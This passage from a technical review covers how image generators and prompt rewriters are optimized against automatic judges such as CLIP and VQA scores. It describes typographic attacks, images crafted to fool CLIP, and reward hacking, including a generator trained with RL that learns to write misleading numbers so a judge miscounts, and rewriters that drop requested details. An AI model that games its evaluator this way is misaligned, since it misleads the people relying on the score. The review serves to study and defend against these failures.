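CLIP can also select among finished pictures. DALL-E is a 12-billion-parameter model that builds a picture from 1,024 tokens, or small coded pieces, one after another. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) had it generate 512 pictures per caption and used CLIP to rank them. For the public examples in *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI showed the top 32 of 512 and wrote that this could have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". Both accounts compare the procedure to AttnGAN's matching loss, but DALL-E, unlike AttnGAN, was not trained on the score.

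Selection is a weaker form of optimization because an invisible pattern tuned to CLIP can be chosen only if DALL-E happens to draw it, which is very unlikely in 512 tries.

Ramesh and colleagues found that FID and Inception Score improved as CLIP ranked more pictures per caption, with diminishing returns beyond 32. Neither measure uses the caption, so the improvement is weak evidence of faithfulness. They also asked people to compare DALL-E with DF-GAN, one of the best earlier generators. Five people voted on each comparison, and DALL-E's picture won 93.3% of the time for matching the caption and 90.0% for realism. CLIP had picked each DALL-E picture from 512, so these results reflect both models.

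Nichol and colleagues' comparison of GLIDE with DALL-E gives indirect evidence of how much CLIP contributed, because it includes DALL-E both with and without reranking. GLIDE used classifier-free guidance and no reranking. The temperature in the table controls how randomly DALL-E samples its tokens, with lower values favoring likely ones.

| DALL-E setting | GLIDE wins on realism | GLIDE wins on caption match |
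|---|---|---|
| No reranking, temperature 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| No reranking, temperature 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| Reranked, temperature 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| Reranked, temperature 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| Reranked, temperature 1.0, GLIDE blurred | 72% | 63% |
| Reranked, temperature 0.85, GLIDE blurred | 66% | 61% |

The win rates over DALL-E in the introduction to *GLIDE*, 87% for realism and 69% for caption match, come from the reranked setting at temperature 0.85. Reranking cut GLIDE's win rate on caption match by 11 or 12 points, depending on the temperature, so people could see part of what CLIP had selected for. Reranking had little effect on realism, shifting the result 2 points in DALL-E's favor at one temperature and 3 points against it at the other.

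The last two rows deal with blur, which DALL-E introduces when it compresses pictures into tokens. To account for this, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compression. At the lower temperature, GLIDE's lead on realism fell from 87% to 66%, and its lead on caption match fell by 8 points, although the compression changed only fine detail. This supports the suspicion that people's judgments of a match depend partly on how good the picture looks.

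### Credit for written words

CLIP can read text in a picture, and it scores the picture higher for containing the right words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some single units in a CLIP model respond to a concept in any form. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI reports that activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because a handwritten note in the picture said "iPod". Goh and colleagues named this use of text a typographic attack.

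A faithfulness score measures how well a picture fits one prompt, so an apple labeled "iPod" should get no credit when the prompt is for an iPod. CLIP's answer is arguably not a mistake in a test with only single labels, because it read the word in the picture correctly and could not choose "an apple with a note on it".

Optimization leads to this shortcut even when nobody plans an attack. For the prompt "Yeti taking a selfie", Frans and colleagues got a drawing with letters resembling "Yeti" in one corner, and a drawing for "hashtag" repeated the word many times. They could reduce the writing by also penalizing similarity to the phrase "Words and text". Averaging over altered copies of the image doesn't prevent the problem, because a word usually stays readable when it is shifted or recolored. Some generators later trained with reinforcement learning also learned to write text in their images.

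The weakness has persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Many models that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP image encoder, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that misleading text affects their answers too, so a VQA-based judge may inherit the weakness. Repairs are getting better. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports improvements of up to 19.6% on a test with misleading text, without retraining. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9% from suppressing the parts of CLIP that carry written text, with a loss of at most 1% in ordinary accuracy.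 A judge repaired this way might do worse on prompts that ask for a sign or a label.

### One image for many captions

A picture can also score high with no relevant content at all. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions at once. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, always raising the similarity to whichever caption currently matched worst:

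maximize over x: the smallest of cos(x, c₁), …, cos(x, cₙ)

The captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings had CLIP similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, while the optimized image, which shows nothing recognizable, had 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. CLIPScore multiplies similarity by 2.5, which gives the optimized image about 1.35 and the matching painting roughly 0.75. In a second test, an image optimized for 25 categories of objects and animals outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs, on average, in 975 categories it was not optimized for.

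Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the modality gap. CLIP's training leaves image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, so even a natural picture that fits its caption perfectly has a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. An unnatural image can score much higher because its vector can lie much closer to the text region, where it is close to many captions at once.

When the search started from an ordinary picture and could change each color value by at most 15 out of 255, the fooling image still resembled that picture, apart from some odd surface patterns, and scored 0.45 to 0.49 on the ten titles. An evolutionary search that used only CLIP's scores, without gradients, also produced an image that narrowly outscored the paintings. It took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or some 560,000 images, and each round built on the last. Choosing among 512 independent samples, as DALL-E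 did, is a far weaker search. Newer models of the same general type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

The signal in these images is spread over the whole picture, and cropping or covering part of it weakens the effect. This may be one reason random crops helped the early CLIP programs. Freiberger and colleagues also tried to fix CLIP by moving its image and text vectors closer together. The image that had outscored 99.92% of photographs then outscored only 3.2%, but a new image optimized against the modified model outscored 63.2%.

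## 2022–2026: language models that rewrite prompts to raise the score

The early CLIP programs changed the picture or chose among finished ones. Another way to raise a score is to change the words. A language model rewrites the user's prompt, the generator draws from the rewrite, and a judge scores the result. The generator's weights stay as they were, so the method also works with commercial generators whose weights outsiders cannot access. If p is the user's prompt and q is a rewrite, the aim is to

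maximize over q: average of S(p, picture drawn from q)

where S is the score and the average runs over several samples of starting noise.

Rewriting prompts, like choosing among finished pictures, is unlikely to produce the invisible pixel patterns that fool CLIP. But rewriting can lead to pictures that choosing would rarely find, because it can add details that the original prompt would seldom produce, such as a plain background.

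### Promptist

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a rewriter called Promptist from GPT-2, a small language model. They first trained it to imitate prompts from the website Lexica, where people typically add artist names and phrases like "highly detailed" to a description. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

aesthetic gain + min(20 × cos(p, picture) − 5.6, 0) − KL penalty

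The aesthetic gain is the difference in predicted beauty between images generated from the rewrite and those generated from the original. The middle term depends on the images' CLIP similarity to the original prompt. It is zero when the similarity is 0.28 or more, and below that each drop of 0.01 lowers the term by 0.2 points. This cap removes any reward for raising the similarity above 0.28. However, the beauty predictor also uses CLIP's image vectors, so both terms share an encoder.

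On prompts from real users, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 and the average similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Under the formula, the fall in similarity subtracts about 0.4 points and the aesthetic gain adds 0.79, so the total rose even though the pictures matched the prompts less closely. Hao and colleagues considered 0.26 relevant enough. Their three annotators generally preferred the pictures from Promptist's rewrites, but they were judging how pleasing the pictures were. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) tested Promptist on COCO captions and found that it lowered a question-based faithfulness score by 3 to 4 points.

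### OPT2I

Mañas and colleagues wanted to raise faithfulness itself. Their program, OPT2I, trains nothing and starts a new search for each prompt:

1. The generator draws four pictures from the user's prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. The judge scores them against the user's prompt, and the program averages the scores.
3. A language model, Llama-2 or GPT-3.5, reads the user's prompt and the five best versions so far, with their scores overall and for each element.
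4. It writes five new versions. Its instructions are to keep the meaning, work on the elements that failed, and prefer substitution and reordering to additions.
5. The generator draws four pictures from each new version, the judge scores them against the user's prompt, and the program updates the list of best versions.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to 30 times, which makes 150 rewrites and 600 pictures, or until a version gets a perfect score.

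Mañas and colleagues found a single CLIPScore too coarse for the language model to work out what to fix, so they used two more detailed scores. Decomposed CLIPScore computes a CLIPScore for each noun phrase and averages them. For the apples and the cup, it would score "three red apples" and "a blue cup" but not "left of". The other, the Davidsonian Scene Graph score (DSG), is VQA-based and similar to TIFA. It uses only yes-or-no questions and records which depend on which, so that "Is the bike covered in snow?" counts only if there is a bike.

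The table shows the average gains of the best version found, with Llama-2 as the rewriter and the diffusion model LDM-2.1 as the generator. For the paraphrasing column, Llama-2 wrote 150 rewrites without being given any scores, and the program kept the best. PartiPrompts is a collection of difficult, often unrealistic prompts, and Mañas and colleagues used 185 of them.

| Score and prompts | Paraphrasing | OPT2I |
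|---|---|---|
| Decomposed CLIPScore, COCO | +10.0% | +11.9% |
| Decomposed CLIPScore, PartiPrompts | +8.0% | +10.3% |
| DSG, COCO | +10.7 points | +11.2 points |
| DSG, PartiPrompts | +19.2 points | +22.2 points |

The largest gain, 24.9 points, came with a different generator. OPT2I did best in every comparison, but blind paraphrasing achieved 77% to 95% of OPT2I's gain in these four rows. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many wordings and keeping the highest-scoring one, and the feedback added little.

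Picking the highest-scoring of 150 rewrites also favors those that scored well by luck, which is regressional Goodhart. A result from Mañas and colleagues fits this. When they scored each rewrite on one picture instead of four or ten, the best score rose more, while the average over all rewrites rose about the same. A score from one picture is noisier, so luck raises the best score more.

They also checked image quality and diversity on 2,000 COCO captions, using precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that the generated set covers.

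| Prompts | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6 | 81.6% | 47.2% |
| Optimized for DSG | 33.3 | 79.0% | 54.4% |
| Optimized for decomposed CLIPScore | 34.6 | 70.7% | 55.6% |

FID held steady or improved, but precision fell, dropping 11 points when the CLIP-based score was the target. Some rewrites changed the artistic style, making the pictures less like ordinary photographs. Recall rose across the whole collection of pictures, but this doesn't show that a user who repeats a prompt gets more varied pictures. A very specific rewrite could easily make them less varied.

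### Adding detail and changing the request

Two rewrites in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) show the difference between clarifying a request and narrowing it. The paper's program, RATTPO, also uses a language model to search for rewrites, but the model first compares high- and low-scoring rewrites to predict what will raise the judge's score.

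The first prompt is for a painting of a raccoon in formal clothes, holding a cane and a garbage bag. With DSG as the target, RATTPO's guess was that the two objects should be clearly visible and separate. Its rewritten prompt includes "a narrow cane in one paw and a separate large black garbage bag". The user did not ask for a black bag, but the other added details make it easier for the generator to draw both requested objects.

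The second prompt, "A car drives on a road", was rewritten to raise its ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences. The rewrite asks for a classic cream-colored car in a sunny Mediterranean landscape with olive trees and lavender fields. It contradicts nothing in the prompt, and an image generated from it would pass any fair question about the car and the road. But it is worse for someone who wanted a truck-stop highway at night, or ten different ideas for a car advertisement.

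Language models that revise prompts often narrow them by adding details nobody requested. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model revised prompts after failed pictures, and 59% to 74% of its revisions added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. For example, it changed "four brown monkeys" to a family of monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A generator trained on such revisions can learn to add these details itself. When Li and colleagues told the vision-language model to put a sunset in every revision, the share of the trained generator's pictures that showed a sunset rose from 2% to over 80%.

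A rewriter can also drop or change what the user asked for, and the main protection is to score each picture against the original prompt. If OPT2I instead scored each picture against its own rewrite, it could replace "three red apples left of a blue cup" with "a red apple" and get a nearly perfect score. The same picture scored against the original prompt fails on the number of apples, the cup, its color and the position.

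That protection is only partial because the score is an average. Suppose the original prompt yields pictures with the wrong number of apples, on the wrong side of a cup of the wrong color, so that they satisfy three atoms out of six. A rewrite that fixes the number and position but omits "blue" may get five out of six. The score rises even though the generator no longer receives the user's instruction about color. Kim and colleagues used another language model to look for such changes in rewrites of 64 difficult prompts from PartiPrompts. They tested PAG, a rewriter from *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) that reuses Promptist's reward, and found that its rewrites removed or contradicted an object or scene element in 37.5% of cases. PAG's best rewrites still raised the average DSG score slightly, from 0.475 to 0.508.

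The same check found no changes in RATTPO's rewrites and very few in OPT2I's. But the check's instructions exclude compatible additions, so the Mediterranean car passes. *Sem-DPO* (2025) treats drift in meaning as a central failure of rewriters trained on preferences, and weights training examples by how well they preserve the meaning.

Scoring pictures against the original prompt is also only as reliable as the judge. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimized prompt reached a DSG score of 100%, but the pictures still had the wrong number of teacups. One search with decomposed CLIPScore showed over-optimization without any training. The pictures improved for a while, then degenerated as the score kept rising, with some elements grossly overemphasized. Mañas and colleagues warned that searches like theirs could make a judge's failures worse by finding prompts whose pictures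 satisfy it "in an adversarial way".

### Checks on the gains

Luck with the starting noise is the easiest problem to rule out. Kim and colleagues chose rewrites using ten noise samples and reported scores on ten others. On the same 64 difficult prompts, with the generator SDXL-Turbo, DSG still rose from 0.475 to 0.643 with OPT2I and 0.650 with RATTPO. Blind paraphrasing raised it to 0.617, so paraphrasing again accounts for about 85% of OPT2I's gain.

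Kim and colleagues then kept the DSG questions but had a different VQA model answer them. RATTPO's gain shrank from 0.175 to 0.131, so about three quarters of it carried over. The lost quarter may overstate how much RATTPO gamed the original VQA model. The two models gave similar scores to the final images (0.650 from the original and 0.635 from the new one) but differed more on the starting images (0.475 and 0.504). The prompts had been chosen for their low DSG scores, which would lower the original model's starting score if that model was used to choose them. However, both models answered the same questions, so a badly written question would distort both scores.

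In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a rewriter on a vision-language model's pairwise comparisons, which covered image quality as well as faithfulness. A rewriter trained with one generator, FLUX.1-schnell, raised that generator's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.75 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 0.70 to 0.79. Its rewrites evidently don't depend on quirks of the generator it trained with. They could still depend on quirks of a judge, since a style that a judge overrates will be overrated whichever generator draws it. GenEval's detector wasn't used in training, so this result is more convincing than a transfer test scored by the training judge would be.

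Human votes are better evidence. Chen and colleagues showed people images that FLUX.1-dev generated from original and rewritten prompts. People preferred the image from the rewritten prompt for its match to the text 61.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, the automatic judge. They also slightly preferred it for quality (55.2%) and beauty (56.1%). People can therefore see at least part of the gain, and their margin over 50% on text match was about three quarters of GPT-4o's. But the rewriter turned "city skyline in visual novel" into a neon-lit, futuristic skyline at dusk, and a rater who knows only the original prompt has no reason to mark that down, even if the person who wrote the prompt would object.

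After six rounds of training, GPT-4o's ratings for faithfulness kept rising while those for quality and beauty began to fall. Adding a reward for beauty raised the share of comparisons that FLUX.1-schnell won against DALL-E 3 on beauty from 47.6% to 81.8%, but lowered its share on faithfulness from 56.1% to 42.4%, about where it had been without any rewriting. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra objects and ornaments distract from the main subject.

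### Rewriting and published scores

Many developers now routinely rewrite prompts. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter used with the generator HunyuanImage 2.1, and *APE* (2026) trains one for both generating and editing images. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) tests its rewriter on four generators and compares it with the rewriters supplied with two of them. *PromptRL* trains the rewriter and the generator together. A benchmark score obtained with rewriting therefore measures the language model and the generator together. That is reasonable if users get both, but the score is not comparable with that of a generator given the original prompt.

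The difference is often larger than the gap between competing models. The first two rows below come from Chen and colleagues, who used their own rewriter. The other rows come from Kamath and colleagues, who used rewritten GenEval prompts published with the generator BAGEL.

| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.79 | 0.68 |
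| FLUX.1-dev | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.81 | 0.87 |

FLUX.1-dev with rewritten prompts scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with the original ones, but Gemini scores higher when both models get rewritten prompts or both get the originals. The two groups' scores for FLUX.1-dev differ by 7 points even with the original prompts, so other settings matter too. In Chen and colleagues' test, much of FLUX.1-dev's gain came from position, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.58. Showing a language model some examples of good rewrites, without training it, raised the position score to 0.54. Rewriting probably did help the generator, since people in Kamath and colleagues' study also accepted more of the pictures when the prompts were rewritten.

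Rewriting instead lowered Janus-Pro's GenEval score, with counting dropping from 0.59 to 0.38. Yet it improved Janus-Pro's results on two other tests of faithfulness, including TIFA, where its score rose from 0.85 to 0.88. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro was overfitted to GenEval. If so, its high score depended on GenEval's short, fixed phrasing, and rewriting removed that advantage. The size of the drop also depended on the rewriter, since versions trained with other generators lowered Janus-Pro's GenEval score only to 0.74 or 0.75.

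No fixed correction can make scores with and without prompt rewriting comparable. Rewriting widened the gap between GenEval and human judgments for four of the six generators that Kamath and colleagues tested both ways, by 2.5 points on average, and narrowed it for the other two, by 3.3 points on average. Generators can also process the same rewritten prompt differently. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev use CLIP's text encoder, which cuts a prompt off after 77 tokens, although the lost text is mostly about style.

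Developers have also not published the details of their rewriting methods, so Kamath and colleagues had to use BAGEL's prompts. For GenEval 2, they released the instructions they gave GPT-4o for rewriting, but they encourage researchers to use any technique they prefer, so scores on the new benchmark can also vary with the rewriting method.

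## 2023–2024: the first reinforcement learning on faithfulness rewards

In 2023 several groups began to change the weights of diffusion models, which prompt rewriting leaves alone, so that their images would score higher. AttnGAN had trained on a matching score in 2017, but it generated each image in a single pass and its scoring model was differentiable. Diffusion models take dozens of steps, and some of the new scoring models, such as one that describes the image in words, had no usable gradient. Reinforcement learning still works in these cases because it needs only the score, not its gradient.

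### Fifty decisions and one reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so it needs the probability of each output. Nobody can compute this exactly for a diffusion model's finished picture, because countless sequences of intermediate pictures could lead to it. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a separate decision.

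Given the prompt c and the noisy picture xₜ, the decision at step t is which slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁ to draw from the bell curve around the predicted mean μ. The probability of that single draw has a simple formula. Every step earns zero reward except the last, when the judge scores the finished picture x₀. The update to the weights follows

gradient = average of Σₜ r(x₀, c) × ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

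where r is the reward, the sum runs over the steps (50 in these experiments) and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Since p is a bell curve, log p is largest when μ equals the picture that the program actually drew. A positive reward therefore pulls the prediction at every step toward the choice made there.

Black and colleagues also subtracted the prompt's average reward from each picture's reward and divided the result by the prompt's standard deviation. Training then makes all 50 choices behind a picture of the apples and the cup more likely if the picture scores above average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. The judge's score doesn't show which step or which part of the picture earned the reward, so the method has to average over many pictures, 256 per round.

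To get four updates from each round, Black and colleagues multiplied each step's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They clipped this ratio so that a step stops contributing once its ratio has moved more than 0.0001 from 1 in the direction the reward favors. Clipping limits how far the generator can move in one round, but not over many rounds. Later methods such as Flow-GRPO also treat denoising as a chain of decisions.

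### A caption as the reward

To reward faithfulness, Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA answer the question "what is happening in this image?". BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then estimated how much of the prompt the answer covered. For the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", an answer that mentions only a dolphin earns a lower reward than one that also mentions the bike.

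Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The reward rose, and the sample pictures came to match their prompts much better. The original generator had never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped. It improved on that prompt because learning from other prompts carried over. The improvement also extended to a new activity, taking an exam. Black and colleagues reported no human ratings of faithfulness, so the only evidence for a real gain is the training judge's scores and the samples.

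Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggested that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. Only the second would mean that training had exploited the judge, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The result for counting was clearer. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing the right count. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". The writing misled LLaVA about the number, much as an "iPod" label had led CLIP to classify an apple as an iPod. DDPO had no access to LLaVA's gradient, so most likely a few early pictures happened to contain letter-like marks that improved LLaVA's description,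 and each round of training then made such marks more common.

Black and colleagues knew of no general remedy. For each method, they checked the saved versions of the model by hand and chose the last one before the pictures deteriorated. The reward alone doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to look at the pictures.

### Following the judge's gradient

If the judge is differentiable, training can use its gradient directly. This is possible with CLIP, with ImageReward and with PickScore, another score trained on human preferences. The chain rule gives

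gradient = ∂r/∂x₀ × ∂x₀/∂θ

The first factor measures how a change in each pixel would affect the reward, and the second measures how a change in the weights θ would affect each pixel. Computing the second factor by backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so the methods take shortcuts. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) describes them. ReFL picks a random step in the middle of denoising and computes the gradient for that step only. DRaFT backpropagates through the last few steps, or just the last one. AlignProp also uses only part of the chain.

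Methods that train directly on the scoring model's gradients need far fewer pictures than reinforcement learning, because each picture shows how to change every pixel instead of providing only a single score. But the same kind of gradient had let early CLIP programs raise a picture's score without changing what it showed. Training on direct gradients would plausibly also exploit a scoring model's weaknesses faster.

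In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one score, using either AlignProp or DDPO, and tracked another score not used in training for signs of over-optimization. For example, they trained on an aesthetic predictor and tracked ImageReward.

They describe reinforcement learning as less prone to over-optimization but slower to learn. They also compared pictures with the same predicted beauty score, about 7. AlignProp's pictures all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs, but with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish".

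AlignProp's problems could come partly from how quickly it changes the generator, and not only from its use of the judge's gradient. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO, which doesn't use that gradient, with 2 weight updates per round and again with 100. The version with 100 updates gained reward faster and over-optimized more.

A result from two-step image generators also complicates the claim. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a substitute network to reproduce ImageReward's rankings and kept updating it as the generator changed. Training the generator with the substitute's gradient raised its ImageReward score more than training it with ImageReward's own gradient. ImageReward's gradient also didn't produce the fine-grained noise that another group had reported, although that group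 had used the gradient at an earlier stage, while compressing a many-step generator into a fast one.

Direct gradients raise a score with fewer pictures, so they probably also lead to over-optimization sooner. It is unknown whether they do more damage for the same gain in faithfulness, because these experiments trained on scores for beauty or general preference and checked the results mostly with other models. The turtle example shows that training can find a serious weakness in the judge without using its gradients.

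### Rewards for unfinished pictures

Zhang and colleagues proposed two causes of over-optimization. One is a mismatch between the reward, which depends only on the finished picture, and the generator, which works in steps. They call this a mismatch with the model's inductive bias, meaning the structure built into how it works. Their method, TDPO, adds a critic, a small network that looks at an unfinished picture and predicts its final reward. Each step then receives

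step reward = final reward − critic's prediction

If the critic predicts 6 for a half-finished picture and the finished one scores 7, that step's reward is the difference, 1. Reinforcement learning has long used such subtractions to make training less noisy, so a benefit would not by itself prove that the mismatch causes over-optimization.

The other proposed cause is primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement-learning systems to overfit to their earliest experience. Zhang and colleagues divided the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose output was zero, and tried resetting each kind to random starting values. Resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimization worse, and resetting all the neurons made it worse by a smaller amount. Resetting only the active neurons, every ten rounds, reduced it. They concluded that the active neurons carry the primacy bias and that the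 dormant ones limit over-optimization.

TDPO with these resets did better on held-out scores than DDPO, AlignProp or TDPO with a KL penalty. In the beauty tests, it also beat DDPO and AlignProp on eight animals that were not in the training prompts. The reason for the improvement is less certain, because resetting active neurons also makes the critic less accurate for a while, and that disturbance might help for reasons unrelated to early experience. No humans rated the images. The beauty predictor, PickScore and a third score, HPSv2, all use CLIP-type encoders, so they may share errors. ImageReward uses a different model, BLIP, which makes it a somewhat better check.

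### Losing variety even with a perfect judge

Jena and colleagues argue that training on a reward alone would damage a generator even if the judge had no weaknesses. Suppose two good pictures of the apples and the cup score 0.90 and 0.89. A generator that draws each half the time averages 0.895, while one that always draws the first averages 0.90. In general,

Σ p(x) × r(x) ≤ max r(x)

where p(x) is the probability of picture x. The two sides are equal only if the generator draws nothing but top-scoring pictures. If there is one such picture for a prompt, the best strategy is to draw it every time. Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking, though it doesn't require an error by the judge.

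How much this matters for a faithfulness score depends on how often pictures tie. GenEval scores each picture pass or fail, so a generator could draw a wide variety of correct pictures and still get the maximum. The proof allows for this, since any mixture of pictures tied for the top score is optimal. Two pictures will rarely get exactly the same VQAScore, so training on it is more likely to favor one picture over another that is equally correct.

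DRaFT's developers had blamed the collapse on flaws in the reward models. One fix they tried was dropout, which switches off a random part of the judge each time it scores a picture. The pictures still collapsed with dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues explain why. The random choice u of what to switch off doesn't depend on the picture, so over many updates the generator is really maximizing

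r̃(x) = average over u of r(x, u)

Averaging over dropout produces another fixed score, which some picture maximizes. Dropout can change which picture that is, but the generator still gets the highest average by drawing only that picture.

The argument holds for variety, but it doesn't rule out that dropout could make the judge more accurate. *FuseDream* averages CLIP's score over altered copies of a picture, which also creates a new fixed score, but one that is harder to exploit. An averaged judge may have fewer exploitable errors even though maximizing its score still leads to repetition.

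### The KL penalty in DPOK

A KL penalty changes the goal itself. DPOK, which another group developed at the same time as DDPO, uses policy gradients with such a penalty and takes ImageReward as its reward. The aim is to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each picture a probability proportional to

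p_original(x) × exp(r(x) / λ)

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a picture's odds against another by only about 1.1, so the generator keeps both. But if the judge overrates a picture by 0.5, the error multiplies those odds by about 148. The penalty protects variety and discourages pictures that the original generator would almost never draw, but it treats deserved and mistaken rewards the same way.

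There is no simple formula for the KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished pictures. Jena and colleagues, following DPOK, use an upper bound that adds up the divergences at each step. In their version this becomes

penalty = λ × Σₜ ‖ε_tuned(xₜ, c) − ε_original(xₜ, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that each model predicts in the picture.

Black and colleagues compared DPOK with DDPO, which had no KL penalty, on four prompts from the DPOK paper. DPOK had trained a separate model for each prompt, while Black and colleagues trained one for all four. DDPO did better on both ImageReward, its training reward, and a held-out beauty score. But within 25,000 scored images, its beauty score began to drop for "four wolves in the park", the counting prompt. DPOK's published results cover only the point after 20,000 scored images, so they don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented that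 drop.

The right strength for the penalty is hard to find. Jena and colleagues added the penalty to DRaFT and tried eight values of its strength, λ, from 0.1 to 50. When they trained on PickScore, the larger generator, SDXL, produced its best-looking pictures at λ = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each value required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

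They also object that the penalty restrains all steps equally. Early steps mostly settle the overall composition, and later ones fill in detail. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, needs no further training and blends the two models' predictions while a picture forms:

prediction = γ(t) × original + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned

The weight γ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, so the original generator determines the composition and the tuned one determines the final details. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred pictures made this way to plain DRaFT's for variety and quality, and the match to the prompt was no worse.

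This is less useful for improving faithfulness, because the number of apples and the side of the cup they are on depend heavily on the early steps, which the original generator controls. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report no significant improvement in how well pictures matched their prompts. Models tuned with plain DRaFT consistently got lower CLIP scores than the original generators, even though training had raised their preference scores. Part of the drop may come from style, since the tuned models drew cartoon-like pictures for prompts that asked for a photo.

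### Comparing a prompt with its alternatives

Another approach is to improve the judge. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how well existing judges agree with people. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts with 50 pictures each from Stable Diffusion 2.1. 150 of the prompts specify one to six copies of an object, 300 specify two different objects, and 100 come from varied sources. Three people labeled each of the 27,500 pictures as a good or bad match for its prompt, and about 42% were good matches by majority vote.

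The table shows AUROC, the probability that a good picture outscores a bad one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. TextNorm is Kim and colleagues' own method.

| Judge | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

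On counting, CLIP and BLIP-2 did only slightly better than chance. Even PickScore, the best existing metric for counting, got 0.18 on the prompt for six chairs, which means it usually scored wrong pictures higher than correct ones. The per-prompt figures are noisy because each is based on only 50 pictures.

TextNorm asks how much better a picture fits its prompt than it fits similar prompts with a different meaning. For the apples and the cup, these might ask for two apples or a green cup. GPT-4 writes the alternatives for complicated prompts, and simple rules are often enough for the rest. The new score is

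exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/τ))

where r₀ is the old score for the real prompt, rᵢ is the old score for alternative i, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose there is one alternative and τ is 0.01. A picture that scores 0.23 for both prompts gets 0.50. A picture that scores 0.22 for the real prompt and 0.20 for the alternative gets 0.88, although its original score was lower.

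This should block exploits in which a style or texture raises the score for every prompt by the same amount, because the new score doesn't change. It doesn't protect against errors that favor the real prompt over its alternatives. For example, a picture with "six" written on it could still get credit for showing six turtles, because the word fits "six turtles" better than "eight turtles".

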